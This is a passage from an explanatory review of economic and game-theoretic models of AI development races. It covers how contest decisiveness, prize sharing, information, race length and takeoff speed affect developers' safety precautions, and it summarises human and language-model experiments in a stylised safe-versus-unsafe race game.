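Armstrong and colleagues find an information hazard only in highly decisive contests, where rivals take more risks if they know each other's capabilities. rk and Sempere point out that when teams are uncertain about each other's capabilities, a team's expected reward drops gradually rather than abruptly as it falls behind, so removing the uncertainty makes the drop abrupt again.

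Emery-Xu and colleagues compare public capabilities with the case where each state knows only its own. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44 and a prize gap of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous when the contest's decisiveness, m, is above about 6, and private knowledge is more dangerous below that. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from closely matched states. These become much more careful as m falls, because a little extra performance matters most when states are close. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states that gamble without knowing how far behind they are. As m falls, they become more careful only slowly, and they win more often.

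The model is safest when states don't know even their own capabilities. This is always at least as safe as when each state knows only its own. But a government can't easily avoid knowing what its laboratories have achieved, so its practical choice is between disclosing its capabilities and keeping them secret.

The missile race of the 1950s shows the harm secrecy can do. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles, while it had 40 itself. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.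 The case is better evidence that a state will rush when it believes it is far behind than that it will give up safety. The missile race also had no single winner of the kind the model assumes.

### When the loser's system is also dangerous

So far, only the winner's precautions have affected the risk. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect it too. Overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety level, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ. Only the winner's level counts when γ = 1, and both count equally when γ = 0.5.

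This creates a form of moral hazard, since a state bears less of the cost of its own carelessness. If it wins, lowering its safety by 0.1 reduces overall safety by only 0.1γ. If it loses, its carelessness spoils the rival's victory, which it values at only 1 − η. When nobody knows any capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η),

as long as safety was not already at its maximum with room to spare. At η = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.55. The risks below use the same range of capabilities as before.

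| Decisiveness (m) | Only the winner's precautions matter | Both states' precautions matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 46% |
| 10 | 11% | 51% |

Halving decisiveness almost eliminates the risk in the first case but hardly reduces it in the second. When each state knows its own capability, the loser's influence is also a problem, because losers tend to be weaker and more reckless. A race can therefore be quite indecisive and still very dangerous if several developers deploy systems that could harm everybody.

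### A share of the prize or a chance of all of it

Dividing the prize does not by itself make a contest less dangerous if developers care only about their average reward. To such a developer, a 60% share is equivalent to a 60% chance of the whole prize, so an extra percentage point is worth the same in both cases.

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, calculated equilibrium effort in three contests with a prize of 100. Each player's performance is its effort multiplied by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, and an effort of e costs e²/100. If the best performer takes the whole prize, each player's effort is 70.7 and its expected profit is zero. If performance only determines each player's chance of winning the whole prize, effort falls to 34.6 and expected profit rises to 38. Sharing the prize in proportion to performance gives the same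 effort and profit, so the reduction in waste comes from making the contest less decisive, not from dividing the prize.

In the laboratory, players put more effort into the lottery than into the shared contest. Cason and colleagues also measured how much each player enjoyed winning for its own sake. Players who enjoyed it more tried harder in every contest, but their enjoyment made less difference when the prize was shared.

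Risk aversion can have the opposite effect. *Optimality of Winner-Take-All Contests* (Liu and Treich, 2019) finds that players who are both risk-averse and prudent put more effort into a shared contest than into the equivalent lottery. (Prudent people save more when their future income becomes less certain.) A lottery makes effort less attractive to these players because they must pay for their effort even if they lose, which is when money matters most to them.

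Suppose two players in Liu and Treich's model each have 100, compete for a prize of 100 under the ratio form with m = 1, and value wealth by its logarithm. Each spends 25 if the prize is shared but only about 22 if one player wins it all. Risk-neutral players would spend 25 in both cases. Liu and Treich also consider guaranteeing the loser part of a fixed prize fund, which always lowers effort among risk-neutral players but may raise it among players who are risk-averse and prudent. So narrowing the gap between winner and loser doesn't always reduce effort, although these results concern costly effort and don't include a shared disaster.

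A share of the prize also stops being equivalent to a chance of winning all of it when the number of dangerous systems depends on how the prize is divided. If one developer wins everything, perhaps only its system is deployed, whereas two developers who share a market both deploy theirs. If each system independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the risk of disaster is 10% with one system and 19% with two.

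Developers may respond to the extra danger by being more careful, since their own system can now cause a disaster even if the rival has most of the market. Suppose two evenly matched developers share the market, and a failure of either system destroys the whole reward. Under the same contest formula, each chooses

s = (4 − 2η)/(mη),

instead of 2/(mη). At m = 5 and η = 1, both formulas give 0.4. The risk is 60% if only the winner deploys and 84% if both do. At η = 0.5, a single deployer would choose 0.8, for a risk of 20%, while developers that share the market would take complete precautions. For m = 5, sharing is more dangerous only if the prize gap is above about 0.69.

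This result is more encouraging than Emery-Xu and colleagues' extension because the two models combine the systems' risks differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues average the two safety levels, so each developer's precautions count for less when both levels matter. Here, one failure is enough to cause a disaster, so each developer's precautions always count in full. Which assumption is better depends on whether one developer's care can make up for another's carelessness.

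### Making defeat less costly

Narrowing the prize gap is a separate way to reduce the pressure to race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose whether to race or pause development of superintelligence. A state that wins after racing has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. C is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

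There are two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state will pause if its rival pauses. Above the upper one, it will pause even if its rival races. For equally capable states, they are

- lower: W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × 1/2 − 1
- upper: sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × 1/2 − 1

where W is the prize gap, s = 0.85 is the safety level of a state that races, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing improves its odds. A smaller σ makes the contest more decisive.

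| Prize gap (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause becomes stable above | A state pauses even if its rival races above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |

Between the thresholds, both racing and pausing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Reducing W to 0.7 makes a mutual pause possible at about the same value of C as doubling σ does, but doubling σ does much more to remove the need for trust. To lower the upper threshold to 2.2 by changing only the prize gap, W would have to fall to about 0.32.

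Reducing the prize gap can have a larger effect when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader's capability is higher by 0.2, σ is 0.1 and C is 3. At W = 1, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races to overtake it. The laggard would pause only if C were above about 3.6. At W = 0.7, that threshold falls to 2.2, so both states pause.

In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe didn't deter either player, because each expected the other to deploy an equally dangerous system. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win and avoid the catastrophe, so C affects its choice. But racing always carries the same 15% risk, so the model can show whether a state would pause, but not whether it would race somewhat more carefully.

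### Frustrated laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, adds the possibility of waiting. Two states learn about a technology over time, and each decides whether to deploy it before knowing how to minimise the risks. A more capable version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster. Greater enmity, which again means a larger prize gap, never makes the safest equilibrium in this model safer.

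How the gap in capability affects the risk depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so the shared risk is lower when one state is clearly ahead. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance, it will gamble on a system it doesn't understand well. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can compete with a safer version of equal power.

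In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader always takes more risks when its lead is small than when it is large. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that draws level has another reason to be careful, because it may win later with a technology it has learned to control, so close races are not necessarily the most dangerous.

It also gives a reason to doubt that less decisive contests are always safer. A hostile laggard has more reason to gamble if a relatively weak system can still win, whereas it might wait or give up if a weak system had no chance. The laggards in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model face a similar temptation to gamble, but they can't keep learning and deploy later.

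Safety research can also backfire in the model. Suppose a state would refuse to deploy a system with a 20% risk of disaster but would accept 15%. Research that lowered the risk from 20% to 15% would then raise the chance of disaster from zero to 15%. Economists call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem when enmity is high, because a state that would deploy its most dangerous system anyway can only benefit from making it safer.

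### Deploying first or waiting to learn

For companies, the advantage of being first is often a larger market share. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can deploy an AI system now or test it privately and deploy later. If one deploys first and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market after the other enters. It might keep more than half because its users' data improves the system or because customers find switching troublesome. If k is 0.5, being first brings no lasting advantage.

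In the simplest case, private tests reveal perfectly whether a system is safe, so the firms would earn more in total if both waited. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, a safe system earns 1 in each period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its owner 4.5. A firm that deploys to the whole market immediately expects to lose 0.1 in the first period (0.8 − 0.9). Being first helps later only if both systems are safe, because an unsafe rival would never enter. If the firms' systems are similar enough that both are safe 72% of the time, and the firms value both periods equally, the later gain is 0.72 × (k − 0.5).

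The first-mover advantage then determines what the firms do:

- If k is below about 0.57, both firms wait.
- If k is between about 0.57 and 0.64, both waiting and both deploying are equilibria.
- If k is above about 0.64, each firm deploys immediately whatever the other does.

In the middle range, each firm deploys because it expects its rival to, in which case the two share the first-period loss. If both waited, each would expect a profit of 0.44 instead of 0.39. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. It is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, because the technologies are then more likely to both be safe, which would leave the firms competing for the same customers later.

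When private tests are unreliable, a firm has a different reason to wait, which is to learn from what happens to its rival. Suppose the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and private tests detect an unsafe system only half the time. With the other numbers unchanged, both firms deploy immediately if k is above about 0.56. Below that, one firm deploys and the other waits to see whether anything goes wrong. At k = 0.55, the firm that waits expects to earn 0.36, compared with 0.35 if it also deployed.

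Choi and colleagues find that firms can even wait longer than would maximize their joint profits, because each wants the other to release a system first and reveal whether it is safe. This result assumes that the waiting firm would survive a disaster. In their model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, and it loses nothing if its rival's system fails. If the first unsafe system could destroy both firms, waiting would not protect the second firm, and there might be nobody left to learn from the failure.

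## Games with interim earnings and a final prize, and how people play them

AI developers earn money while they compete, and some also expect an enormous prize at the end. In a model that includes both rewards, the length of the race determines how much each one matters. A prize of 10,000 points is worth 100 points a round in a race of 100 rounds, but only 0.01 points a round in a race of a million rounds. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) built a game around this comparison, and two later experiments had people and language models play a version of it.

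### Safe and unsafe rounds

In a model by Han and colleagues, two teams race to complete W development steps and reach "AI supremacy", meaning dominance in some field through AI. In each round, a team plays either safe or unsafe. A safe team pays a cost c and advances one step. An unsafe team pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1, so it can finish in W/s rounds. In every round, the teams also divide a benefit b from their existing AI products in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish takes the prize B, and teams that finish together split it.

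With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a team earns the following in each round before the prize.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Team plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Before counting the risk of disaster, a team earns more by playing unsafe, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe teams also earn more than two safe ones, since neither pays for safety. The drawback of unsafe play is the risk of a disaster, in which the winner loses everything it has earned and the loser keeps its earnings. The probability of a disaster is p if the winner always played unsafe and p/2 if it did so half the time.

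Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players in a large population tend to copy those who earn more. This avoids assuming that the teams can work out their best strategies. Some players always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they play safe in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. Roughly, one strategy displaces another if it earns more against opponents who are evenly divided between the two.

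If the race is short, B/W is much larger than b and only the prize matters. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so their average reward per round is s times as large if there is no disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for the teams if (1 − p)s is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s,

which is 33% at s = 1.5. But safe play displaces unsafe play only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is 78%. The 3 comes from the way the prize is won. An unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe team gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Against an even mix of opponents, unsafe play therefore wins three times as much of the prize.

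When p is between 33% and 78%, both teams would be better off if they both played safe, but most of the population becomes unsafe. In a simulated race with W = 100 and p = 75%, unsafe players made up 81% of the population. At p = 90%, they almost disappeared. Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because a team that plays safe even once against an always-unsafe rival stays behind and loses the prize.

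Extra teams make the problem worse, since a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones. With N teams, the upper limit becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams the limit is 94%, so unsafe play can take over even when it almost guarantees a disaster for the winner.

### What changes in a longer race

If the race is long enough, B/W is much smaller than b, so the prize hardly matters. A conditionally safe team then loses a little to an unsafe rival in the first round and earns as much as the rival in every later round. Two conditionally safe teams stay safe throughout. When Han and colleagues simulated a race of a million rounds at p = 75%, unsafe players made up only 13% to 20% of the population, under both strong and weak monitoring.

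The change is gradual. The figures below follow from the model's payoffs for a prize of 10,000 and no monitoring. The last column uses the same payoffs, except that a disaster wipes out both teams' earnings instead of only the winner's.

| Rounds (W) | Prize per round (B/W) | Mutual safety pays the teams better if p is above | Conditional safety displaces unsafe play if p is above | The same threshold if a disaster ruins both teams |
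|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 34% | 77% | 78% |
| 2,500 | 4 | 40% | 62% | 73% |
| 25,000 | 0.4 | 48% | 35% | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

In the shorter races, the teams are too reckless for their own good across a wide range of risks. Han and colleagues conclude that such races need outside incentives, such as rewards and sanctions, whereas in long races reciprocity between the teams may be enough. In the two longest races, the teams can be too cautious. For example, at p = 40% and a million rounds, conditional safety spreads although two teams would earn more if both were unsafe.

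That reversal depends on who suffers from a disaster. A conditionally safe team that faces an unsafe rival also plays unsafe from the second round on. It finishes half a step behind, so it collects nearly the same earnings as the winner and bears none of the risk. If a disaster ruined both teams, the trailing team would lose this protection. As the last column shows, a longer race would still bring the teams' behaviour closer to their common interest, but it would no longer make them too cautious. Neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race.

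A long race in this model differs somewhat from a gradual takeoff. A gradual takeoff gives developers more time to sell products before anyone reaches the goal, which lowers B/W. But if the prize were 100 times as large, a race of 10,000 rounds would be as dangerous as one of 100. The model therefore supports the usual pairing only if the prize does not grow with the time needed to win it. The teams' beliefs also matter. Han and colleagues warn that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce safety precautions.

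Monitoring also has different effects in long and short races. In the model, an unsafe team that is caught earns nothing from its products in that round. This can discourage unsafe play in a long race, where those earnings are most of the reward, but it makes almost no difference in a short race, because the team can still win the prize. A regulator who expected a short race would have to put the unsafe team's prize at risk or slow the team down.

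*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues, takes the second approach. After a rival makes an unsafe move, a safe team can slow it down, but in doing so also slows itself. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both teams, safety spreads in a short race whenever p is above 33%, the same threshold above which safety benefits the teams. Below 33%, punishment can slow teams that would do better to race fast, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They find that rewarding safe teams with extra speed avoids this problem. Their case against over-regulation again assumes that the risk falls mainly on individual developers or users. If a disaster harmed everyone, 33% would be far too high a risk to leave unregulated.

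Abraham and colleagues apply a similar distinction to states in their RAND model. They define AGI as a discontinuous change, with payoffs materially different from those of existing AI. In their basic game, two countries each choose once between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI, and the other still gains something by adopting it later. The gap between these two payoffs is a country's only reason to hurry. Raising its chance of being first from 50% to 60%, for example, would be worth a tenth of the gap.

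Abraham and colleagues also extend the game over time and allow for incremental progress before AGI. They mainly conclude that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

### How people play

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested a version of this game on people. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant ran a company that competed with one other participant's, and could see both companies' moves, earnings and progress. Each round's earnings were those in the first table above. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5.

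Every race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an expected length of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Spread over nine rounds, the prize was worth about 11 points a round, compared with a benefit of 4, so this was a fairly short race by Han and colleagues' measure. But moving faster did not end the race sooner, because it ended at a deadline the players didn't know. In the original model, teams race towards a fixed goal.

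Only winners and tied players risked a setback, which cost them all their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who won with unsafe moves in half the rounds would face a 30% risk in the 60% group. Players who never change their move have the following expected earnings.

| Player's and rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
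|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Player always unsafe, rival always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Player always safe, rival always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 60%, two safe players earn more than twice as much as two unsafe ones. But always playing safe is not an equilibrium once players can use conditional strategies, because a player can make one unsafe move, play safe from then on, and finish half a step ahead to win the whole prize with very little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that unsafe play is the equilibrium at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, and that conditional safety is the only equilibrium at 90%.

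When the risk of a setback is 90%, the loser can end up with more points on average than the winner. Suppose a conditionally safe player meets one who is always unsafe. The conditionally safe player finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 points on average. The winner would have about 118 points without a setback, but the 90% risk reduces its expected earnings to about 12.

With strong copying of successful strategies, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe moves 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People responded much less to the risk. From the second round on, they played unsafe 64% of the time at 10% and 56% at both 60% and 90%. The model can approximate these figures if players copy success only weakly and often try strategies at random, meaning that much of their behaviour is noise.

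Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and it differed from each of the other groups by a statistically significant but modest amount. Participants' taste for risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

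The rival's last move was a much better predictor. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe, which is like a chance of about 65% instead of 50%. The association was stronger among players who had just played unsafe themselves. This supports the idea that developers match one another's corner-cutting, but the analysis was exploratory and can't show that the rival's move caused the response.

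The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, a larger lead was instead estimated to make another unsafe move slightly more likely. These results are hard to interpret partly because unsafe moves put players ahead. Winners played unsafe more often than losers did, but that doesn't show whether caution was a cause or a result of losing.

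### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table gives the share of unsafe moves for five of them, with 20 players in each cell, and for people from the second round on.

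| Players | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, responded most sharply. It played unsafe on nearly every move at 10% and on almost none at 90%. It averaged 33% unsafe moves overall, which implies that it also played mostly safe at 60%, where mutual safety earns 59 points and mutual unsafe play earns 27. But each model was playing against itself, and two copies of one model may settle on mutual safety more easily than two companies would, because the copies are likely to reason the same way.

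GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but an average doesn't show how much individuals differ. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the first five rounds of play into groups with similar moves and positions. People appeared in all 11 groups, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A simulation that used one model to represent every developer would therefore leave out much of the variety that people showed.

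A short instruction could also change the models' behaviour. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. The models' results may therefore be better evidence of how the prompt's wording affects play than of how competition affects safety.

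It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but their moves alone don't show whether they were calculating or following the tone of the prompt.

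Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Han and colleagues' model predicts that short races become steadily more dangerous as teams are added, and neither set of results resembles that pattern. But this is a weak test, because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the prompt.

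### A prize that always goes to the leader

Neither experiment can show whether a winner-take-all reward makes players more reckless, because neither compared it with another way of dividing the prize. Both varied the risk but kept the prize at 100. Whoever was ahead got all of it, whether they led by half a step or by five, unless there was a tie.

A direct test would change only the reward. The players could divide the 100 points in proportion to their progress. Over nine rounds, an always-unsafe player advances 13.5 steps and an always-safe one 9, so the unsafe player would get 60 points instead of 100. To test the effect of awarding the points at the end, the experimenters could give the leader about 11 points after every round and nothing extra at the finish. The average total would be about the same, but no single round would decide most of it. If people played unsafe just as often,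 the final prize would not be the reason for their choices.

To represent a shared catastrophe, the setback would also have to affect both players. In the existing design it affects only the winner, so a participant who expects to finish second can play unsafe without any danger.

Economists have directly compared ways of dividing a prize, but in contests that measured effort rather than safety. In the 2020 experiment by Cason and colleagues, participants put in the most effort when the best performer took the whole prize, as theory predicted. They also put in more effort in a lottery for the whole prize than in an equivalent contest where they shared it, and an earlier version of the paper reports that their earnings in the lottery were lower and more unequal. People may therefore compete harder for an undivided prize than a model based on average earnings would predict, even if luck partly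 decides who gets it.

Sharing a prize can also change who competes. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, let people decide whether to enter a contest. Sharing the prize in proportion to achievement attracted more entrants than giving it all to the winner, and it produced more total achievement. Weaker entrants were less discouraged, while stronger ones performed as well as they did under winner-take-all. A sponsor who wants more inventions would welcome this, but in AI the same effect could mean more developers with dangerous systems, even if each felt less pressure to hurry.

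These contests have no shared disaster, and a participant who tries harder doesn't endanger anyone else. Effort is also a poor proxy for corner-cutting, since a developer can work hard on safety. Fernández Domingos and Han cite other tournament experiments that are closer to the AI race, in which people often took greater risks when the contest was more winner-take-all or when they had little chance of winning.

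## A calibrated takeoff: how much of the speed comes from the contest

Neither of those experiments tested how people would play without the reward for being ahead. Gan removes that reward in a mathematical model and also varies how long the takeoff lasts, so one calculation includes takeoff speed, decisiveness and a shared risk of disaster. The model is calibrated to an illustrative scenario, and its numbers are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

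### From computing power to a prize

In the baseline, three labs each divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Each lab chooses a share, x, for capability research and keeps to it for the whole takeoff. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest.

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff. If K is a lab's computing power, its capability grows at the rate

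φ(F) × √(xK).

Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the computing power to double its pace. Research productivity, φ, rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models help to build their successors. A lab with a research share of 50% finishes in 18 months. With a share of 25% it takes only about 22 months, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

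Meanwhile, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard rate is

(h + k × pace of capability growth) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having a model in use, and k is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Both rise with capability. A year of safety research adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore gives a lab more knowledge by the time it reaches each level of capability, but also more months of exposure at each level.

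At full speed, the probability of a catastrophe during the takeoff is 75%. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in about the last three months. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps its enterprise value, B, and one of them wins a prize of 3B in a logit contest (the difference form, applied to arrival dates). Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the decisiveness. The contest is far from winner-take-all at the baseline κ of 0.075, where a lab one month ahead of two tied rivals wins 35% of the time instead of 33%, and a lab a year ahead wins 55%.

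### Where a racing lab stops speeding up

Gan defines the "value of a month", V, as the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if the takeoff lasts a month longer. At a research share of 50%, V is about 8.3%. If all three labs took one more month, cumulative hazard would fall from 1.39 to about 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

Now suppose that the labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month earlier. Each lab produces a third of the hazard, so the cost to this lab is V/3. It gains 0.25% because it gets its reward a month sooner (the discount rate, r, is 3% a year). Its chance of winning also rises by 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B with a prize of 3B. Its expected reward was 2B, so this is a gain of 2.5%. The lab stops speeding up when V/3 equals 2.75%. For N labs, the general condition is

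V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half.

Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab so as to maximise their joint value, the labs all arrive together. Arriving sooner then wins nobody a larger share of the prize, and the best stopping point is V = r. The racing condition therefore has three parts:

- 0.25% a month from discounting, which a common rule would count too
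- 0.50% because each lab ignores the harm that its speed does to the other two
- 7.5% from the contest for the prize

They add up to 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the hazard 33 times as much as a common rule would require.

| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
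| No reward for speed (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Halving decisiveness (κ) reduces the risk far more than doubling it increases the risk, partly because the racing labs already spend half their computing power on research and can't go above 95%. Halving the prize's share of industry value from 50% to 25% has almost the same effect as halving decisiveness, because the two enter the condition only as a product. Decisiveness and the prize gap combine in the same way in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues when the labs are tied.

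In Gan's model, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', each lab races harder when there are more labs, although Gan gives each new lab its own computing power and their model divides a fixed total among the labs. Gan's result depends partly on the assumption that each lab contributes less to the hazard as more labs join. If each lab's contribution stays fixed, the contest's part of the condition peaks at three labs. Adding a fourth may then slow each lab down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

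The very low research shares in the table are less strange than they look, because computing power would grow about 2,900-fold over 69 months, and 0.06% of it at the end would be more than the labs' entire stock at the start. But the common-rule result depends on nearly six years of uninterrupted growth in computing power, during which the labs would use hardly any of it to improve their models.

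### How much to credit to the contest

Removing the reward for speed lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. A common rule lowers it to 6%, so the contest seems to account for 63 points of the 69-point reduction, or 91%.

The answer is quite different if Gan first makes each lab count all the harm from its own research. The labs still compete for the prize, but they now stop when V is 2.75%, which means a research share of 3.1% and a risk of 33%. Removing the contest then lowers the risk by only another 27 percentage points, or 39% of the gap.

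The order matters because the two forces multiply. The contest makes arriving a month earlier worth 2.5% to a lab. When the lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, that gain can outweigh three times as much hazard, which is how 2.5% becomes 7.5% in the racing condition. Neither order is more correct, and Gan also reports the average of the two results, 65%.

The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The value of a month at a research share of 50% falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, so a much smaller prize is enough to make the labs go that fast. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second, an average of 44%.

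If the risk is below about 11.8%, the labs in the model would go faster than the assumed speed even if arriving early did nothing for their chances of winning. At 10%, for example, the value of a month is 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% that a lab gains from discounting and from ignoring the harm to others. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff and so should probably be lower than the model's. A company may therefore hurry because it wants to win the prize, or because it thinks hurrying isn't very dangerous.

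### Shorter and longer takeoffs

In an appendix, Gan varies the length of the full-speed takeoff from 9 to 36 months. One set of calculations adjusts κ so that racing labs still choose a research share of 50%. Another keeps κ at 0.075 and lets the labs' speed change.

| Full-speed takeoff | κ that fits a 50% share | Research share at κ = 0.075 | Racing risk at κ = 0.075 | Takeoff under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
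|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | none | 95% | 77% | 63 months | 9.8% |
| 12 months | none | 95% | 79% | 65 months | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 0.075 | 50% | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 0.085 | 37% | 70% | 74 months | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 0.096 | 33% | 66% | 84 months | 3.8% |

No value of κ fits the assumed speed if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because delay has two opposite effects. At a research share of 50%, another month adds safety knowledge that reduces the cumulative hazard by about 11%, whether the takeoff lasts 9 months or 18. It also adds exposure, which raises the hazard by 2.6% in an 18-month takeoff but 6.4% in a 9-month one, because the same total danger is spread over fewer months. The value of a month is the difference between these effects, so it drops from about 8.3% in the 18-month takeoff to 4.6% in the 9-month one.

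In the 9-month takeoff, the value of a month is also highest at a research share of 16% and falls above that. Suppose Gan chose κ so that the racing condition held exactly at 50%. A lab that went slightly faster would gain more than it lost from each further month saved, so it would keep speeding up, while a lab that went slightly slower would gain more than it lost from each further month of delay, so it would keep slowing down. A 50% share would therefore satisfy the condition but be worse for the lab than any nearby share. If its rivals stayed at 50%, the lab would do better either to slow almost to a halt or to race at the limit.

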